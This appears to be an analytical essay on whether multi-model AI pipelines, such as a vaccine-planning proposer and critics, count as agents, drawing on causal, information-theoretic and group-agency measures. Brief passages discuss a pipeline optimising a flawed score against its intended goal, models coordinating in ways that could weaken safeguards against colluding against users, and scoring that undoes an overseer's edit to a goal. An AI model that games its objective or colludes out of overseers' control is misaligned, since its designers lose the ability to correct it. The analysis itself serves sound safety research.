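The calculation assumes that somebody has already identified the system. It compares treating the system as one agent with treating it as a device, but doesn't consider treating it as two agents. This matters in the agenda-setting example, where the proposer's goal was 10, the evaluator's was 0, and the result was just under 4. An observer might conclude that the pipeline is a single agent with a goal of 4, and would be surprised when a better fallback plan lowered the result to just under 1. Someone who attributed separate goals to the proposer and the evaluator would have predicted both results.

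### Changing how plans lead to outcomes

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

"Discovering Agents" uses the example of a mouse on ice with a square on either side of it. The mouse reaches the square it aims for 75% of the time and otherwise slips into the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so aiming right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls to 0.1, aiming right gets it only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned about the change will aim left.

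Kenton and colleagues divide the variables in a causal model into two kinds. Object-level variables describe what happens, such as where a mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets the rule by which it depends on the others. An experimenter changes one mechanism and checks whether another changes in response. The mouse's choice of direction is a decision if its rule for choosing changes in response, but would stop changing if the choice no longer affected anything. The mouse's utility is what it ultimately changes its rule to get. It responds to how slippery the ice is only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If you break that link, it will stop responding to the ice.

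We can draw the vaccine pipeline as a chain of arrows from the goal to the proposals, then to the choice, the outcome and the score. The authority's formula calculates the score from the results of the finished campaign, not from the critics' estimates. The arrow from choice to outcome represents the region, including its roads and patients.

Suppose people stop going to mobile clinics. The plan that would have reached 9,500 people now reaches 5,000, and its score falls from 7,400 to 2,900, below the school plan's 7,200. If nobody gives the pipeline this information, its parts respond as follows.

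| Version | Proposals | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | No change | Changes only if the official has heard |
| Single-round | No change | No change |
| Iterated | No change | No change |
| Closed-loop | Change once the monitors report | Changes if the critics read the reports too |
| Jointly trained | Same, and later training may change them further | Same as closed-loop |

The iterated version doesn't respond, despite all its feedback, because its scores come from critics who still believe that the clinics will be full.

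But Kenton and colleagues require only that a system would adapt if it could learn of the change. They count people as agents partly because you can tell people that things are different. You could also tell the pipeline. If the prompts for the proposer and the critics mentioned that patients were avoiding mobile clinics, even the single-round version would probably choose schools.

Whether that makes the single-round version an agent depends on how we draw the graph. The proposer's weights are frozen, so its rule for turning prompts into plans hasn't changed. If we draw the news as an object-level variable, only the input has changed. If we leave the news out of the graph and treat it as the way the system learns about a new mechanism, the pipeline's rule for choosing plans has changed. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the test doesn't define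 a mechanism, and that one model of a mouse contains an agent when drawn with mechanism variables and none when drawn without them.

### Whether retraining counts as responding

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent under this definition. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with* the process that created it as an agent. They treat trained systems the same way. A frozen policy generally fails the test, but the policy and its training process together pass. Retraining therefore counts as responding if the system includes the training process.

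In the jointly trained vaccine pipeline, training adjusts the proposer's weights according to the evaluator's choices. If the critics' assessments never reflect that patients are avoiding mobile clinics, training will keep making mobile-clinic plans more likely. Once the critics assess attendance correctly, training will start to favour schools. So the proposer and its training process adapt to whatever gets chosen, and respond to conditions in the region only through the critics and any reports in the prompt. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the utility of the proposer and its training is having plans chosen rather than having people vaccinated.

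Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement called actor-critic learning. An actor picks the action that a critic rates highest, and the critic learns to make its ratings match the real reward. If the world changes, the critic's rule adapts, and the actor's rule then adapts to the critic's. By their test, the actor and critic count as two agents with different utilities, since the actor's utility depends on how high the ratings are and the critic's on how accurate they are. But they say that a coarser graph, which leaves out the ratings and shows a single agent seeking reward, describes the same system accurately.

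An analyst who models only the critic as an agent could make a serious mistake. In that graph, nothing appears to be trying to influence the reward, because the critic is trained only to predict it, but the actor and critic together do try to influence it. The vaccine critics don't learn as the actor-critic's critic does. If the authority began correcting their estimates against the monitors' figures, the jointly trained version would work much like actor-critic learning, and the coarser description of it as one agent seeking good campaigns would fit better.

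The test can also merge agents that we would want to keep separate. Kenton and colleagues consider a person and a robot that share one utility, where the robot has to learn the person's preferences by watching. Their algorithm assigns every decision to a single agent, which they acknowledge is a mistake. If the official and the pipeline both had exactly what the formula measures as their goal, the algorithm would merge them too, which would be evidence that they share a goal but not that they are one system.

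### Measuring goal-directedness in nats

MacDermott and colleagues wanted a measure that comes in degrees. They call a decision goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that you can predict it well by supposing that it optimises that function. For every level of success, they find the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as to assume as little as possible about the system. When there is only one decision, this behaviour picks option *d* with a probability proportional to *e*^(β*U*(*d*)), where *U* is the utility and β is how strongly the choice depends on it. They then take the β that best predicts what the system does and compare the prediction with a blind guess:

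goal-directedness = average of [ln *P*_β(choice) − ln(1/number of options)]

Suppose there are only two possible vaccine plans, one better than the other, and a proposer that writes either with equal probability. An evaluator that keeps the best of *n* drafts ends up with the better plan with probability *p* = 1 − (½)ⁿ. With two options, some β reproduces *p* exactly, so the measure becomes

ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

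| | Better plan chosen | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer alone | 50% | 0 nats |
| Best of 2 | 75% | 0.13 nats |
| Best of 4 | 94% | 0.46 nats |
| Best of 16 | over 99.99% | 0.69 nats |

A choice between two options can score at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. MacDermott and colleagues get this maximum for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, and 0.19 for one that does so 80% of the time.

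In this example the pipeline has a property that the proposer lacks, which supports treating the whole as more than its parts. But the result depends on what we count as the decision. We could count only the evaluator's choice between two existing drafts. Half the time the drafts are identical, so the choice can't matter. The other half of the time the evaluator always picks the better one, which is worth 0.69 nats. The evaluator alone therefore averages 0.35 nats, which is higher than the score of the best-of-2 pipeline that contains it.

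The measure doesn't identify the source of the pattern either. A proposer that wrote the better plan 80% of the time out of habit would score 0.19 with no evaluator. The measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from working against it. With the flawed critic and 160 drafts, the pipeline almost always picks the plan that is best of the three by the computed objective and worst by the intended one, so it scores close to the three-option maximum of 1.10 nats on both objectives. MacDermott and colleagues note that you could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance, which would separate the two cases.

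A closed-loop pipeline can score higher by making more decisions. Six separate weekly choices with equal stakes, each picking the best of four drafts, would add up to about 2.8 nats, although no single choice would be more goal-directed than it would be on its own. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the total as the amount of evidence for a goal, and more decisions provide more evidence.

Reaching an easy goal provides less evidence of goal-directedness. One experiment measured the goal-directedness of the best possible policy for crossing a small grid beside a cliff. The score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when the goal was extended from one square to three, because many more policies could then succeed. Similarly, the authority would learn little from a pipeline that reached a target of 3,000 vaccinations if almost any plan would have reached it.

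Tom Everitt, a co-author of both papers, has since helped develop a test of goal-directedness for language models. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe how it separates a model's abilities from its willingness to use them. Everitt and his colleagues measure what a model can do in controlled settings, calculate the best result it could get with those abilities, and compare that with its actual result on the whole task. Suppose a vaccine proposer can find care homes with room for a clinic whenever someone asks, but never looks for them while planning. Its plans would be worse than its abilities allow, so it would score as less goal-directed than a weaker model that used all of its abilities.

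### When a group has a view of its own

Philosophers have long faced a similar problem in deciding whether committees and companies are agents. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit say that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how it wants things to be, and the capacity to act on both to make the world match what it wants. Their simplest example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. A group is an agent if, as a whole, it meets these conditions and is reasonably rational, meaning that its beliefs respond to evidence, its attitudes are consistent with one another, and its actions fit its attitudes.

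Consistency is harder for a group than it sounds. Suppose all three vaccine critics judge every question about a plan, and the authority's rule is to adopt the plan if it reaches over 9,000 people and stays within budget.

| | Reaches over 9,000? | Within budget? | Adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critic B | Yes | No | No |
| Critic C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

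Every critic is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit proved in earlier work that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected questions if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, treats all members alike, and decides every question by the same method. To be rational, a group has to give up one of these requirements, for example by voting only on the conditions and deriving the conclusion from them.

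The pipeline with the formula avoids the problem in a related way. Each critic settles one question, about reach, cost or risk, and the software derives the conclusion from their answers. The pipeline therefore ranks the plans even though no critic assesses which is best overall. List and Pettit would regard this as normal for group agents, whose attitudes needn't match those of any member.

By List and Pettit's conditions, the closed-loop version is a fairly good candidate for an agent. The map and the monitors' reports represent how things are, the formula specifies what the pipeline is for, and the executors act on both. If the critics' circular votes replaced the formula, the pipeline would act without a consistent ranking of the plans. The single-round version has beliefs and a goal on the first day, but it can't revise its beliefs when the truck breaks down, so it falls short of the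 conditions as the campaign goes on. The advisory version doesn't rank the plans without the official. The conditions may not carry over to the pipeline, because List and Pettit mostly discuss groups of people, who are already agents, and the proposer and critics may not be. But the conditions concern what the parts do together, so this difference need not rule the pipeline out.

### Ten models guessing a number

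In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for signs that groups of models act as more than a collection of individuals. He had ten copies of GPT-4.1 play a game in which each proposed a whole number and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The models couldn't communicate, and he didn't tell them how many were playing. Their only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 500 and all ten guess 40, the total is too low. If they all then switch to 60, it is too high. To succeed reliably, they have to respond differently from one another.

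Riedl measured synergy, which is information that the parts provide together but not separately. For example, if two people toss coins and win a prize when the results differ, neither coin alone tells you who wins anything, but the two together settle it. One of his tests compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do:

*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(guess now; *V* next)

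*V* is the group's error, *I* is the information one quantity provides about another, and the sum runs over all ten models. A positive *S* means that the group's state predicts its future better than the models' separate contributions do when added together.

He ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the models received only the rules. In the second, each model also had a persona, with details such as an occupation and personality traits. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. Pooled tests found synergy in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the main test at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance, so the test is a poor way to judge any one group.

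Groups in the three conditions solved the game about equally often, but they differed more in how they coordinated. Combinations of guesses reliably predicted the group's next error only when the models were told to think about others, and those groups also had the clearest individual roles. Most of that coordination was between pairs of models, and looking at three at once added little. Synergy alone didn't predict success, but it helped when the models also provided overlapping information, which Riedl takes as a sign that they were aligned on the same goal.

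When he repeated the experiment with other models, a small Llama model mostly failed to break the cycle of overshooting, and Qwen3 sometimes got stuck reasoning about what the others would do. He cautions that he used only one task and that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thought.

Synergy is also a weak test of agency. You can't predict which plan will win from the vaccine drafts alone or the formula alone, but you can from both together. The same is true of the two coins, which have no goal. The experiment does suggest that a sentence in a prompt can change how closely separate models coordinate. Drexler relies on the parts of an open agency being hard to coordinate against their users, so developers who tell the proposer and the critics to anticipate one another may be weakening that protection.

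### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because such measures show how well a formal model fits a system, and the observer chooses the model. A mouse heading for cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its path through the maze could be the same in each case. The goals of vaccinating people and filling appointments were hard to tell apart for the same reason.

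They also point out that the usual causal models contain one agent in an environment that doesn't reason about the agent. If two mice race for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of options grows. A proposer and an evaluator that anticipate each other would pose a similar problem.

Looking inside the models may help with only some of this. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from a network's activations. Such a classifier might reveal a goal in the proposer. It couldn't find one that exists only in the authority's scoring program, because in the single-round version the proposer's activations contain no trace of the scoring formula.

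The people who designed the tests concede much of the objection. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective and say it depends on the observer's prior knowledge. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may only mean you measured the wrong variables. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables you include. For example, if you leave the patients out of the vaccine graph, the critics' estimates can look like the pipeline's ultimate goal.

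But the observer chooses only which variables to include, such as whether to count the monitors as part of the system. Whether the plans change when the monitors report empty clinics doesn't depend on that choice. Speed similarly depends on a frame of reference, yet two people who use the same frame will measure the same speed.

The boundary also needn't be arbitrary if you have a particular question. Suppose the authority wants to know whether it can redirect a campaign by editing the proposer's goal. In the iterated version, the scores may undo that edit, so the boundary for this question has to include the scoring program.
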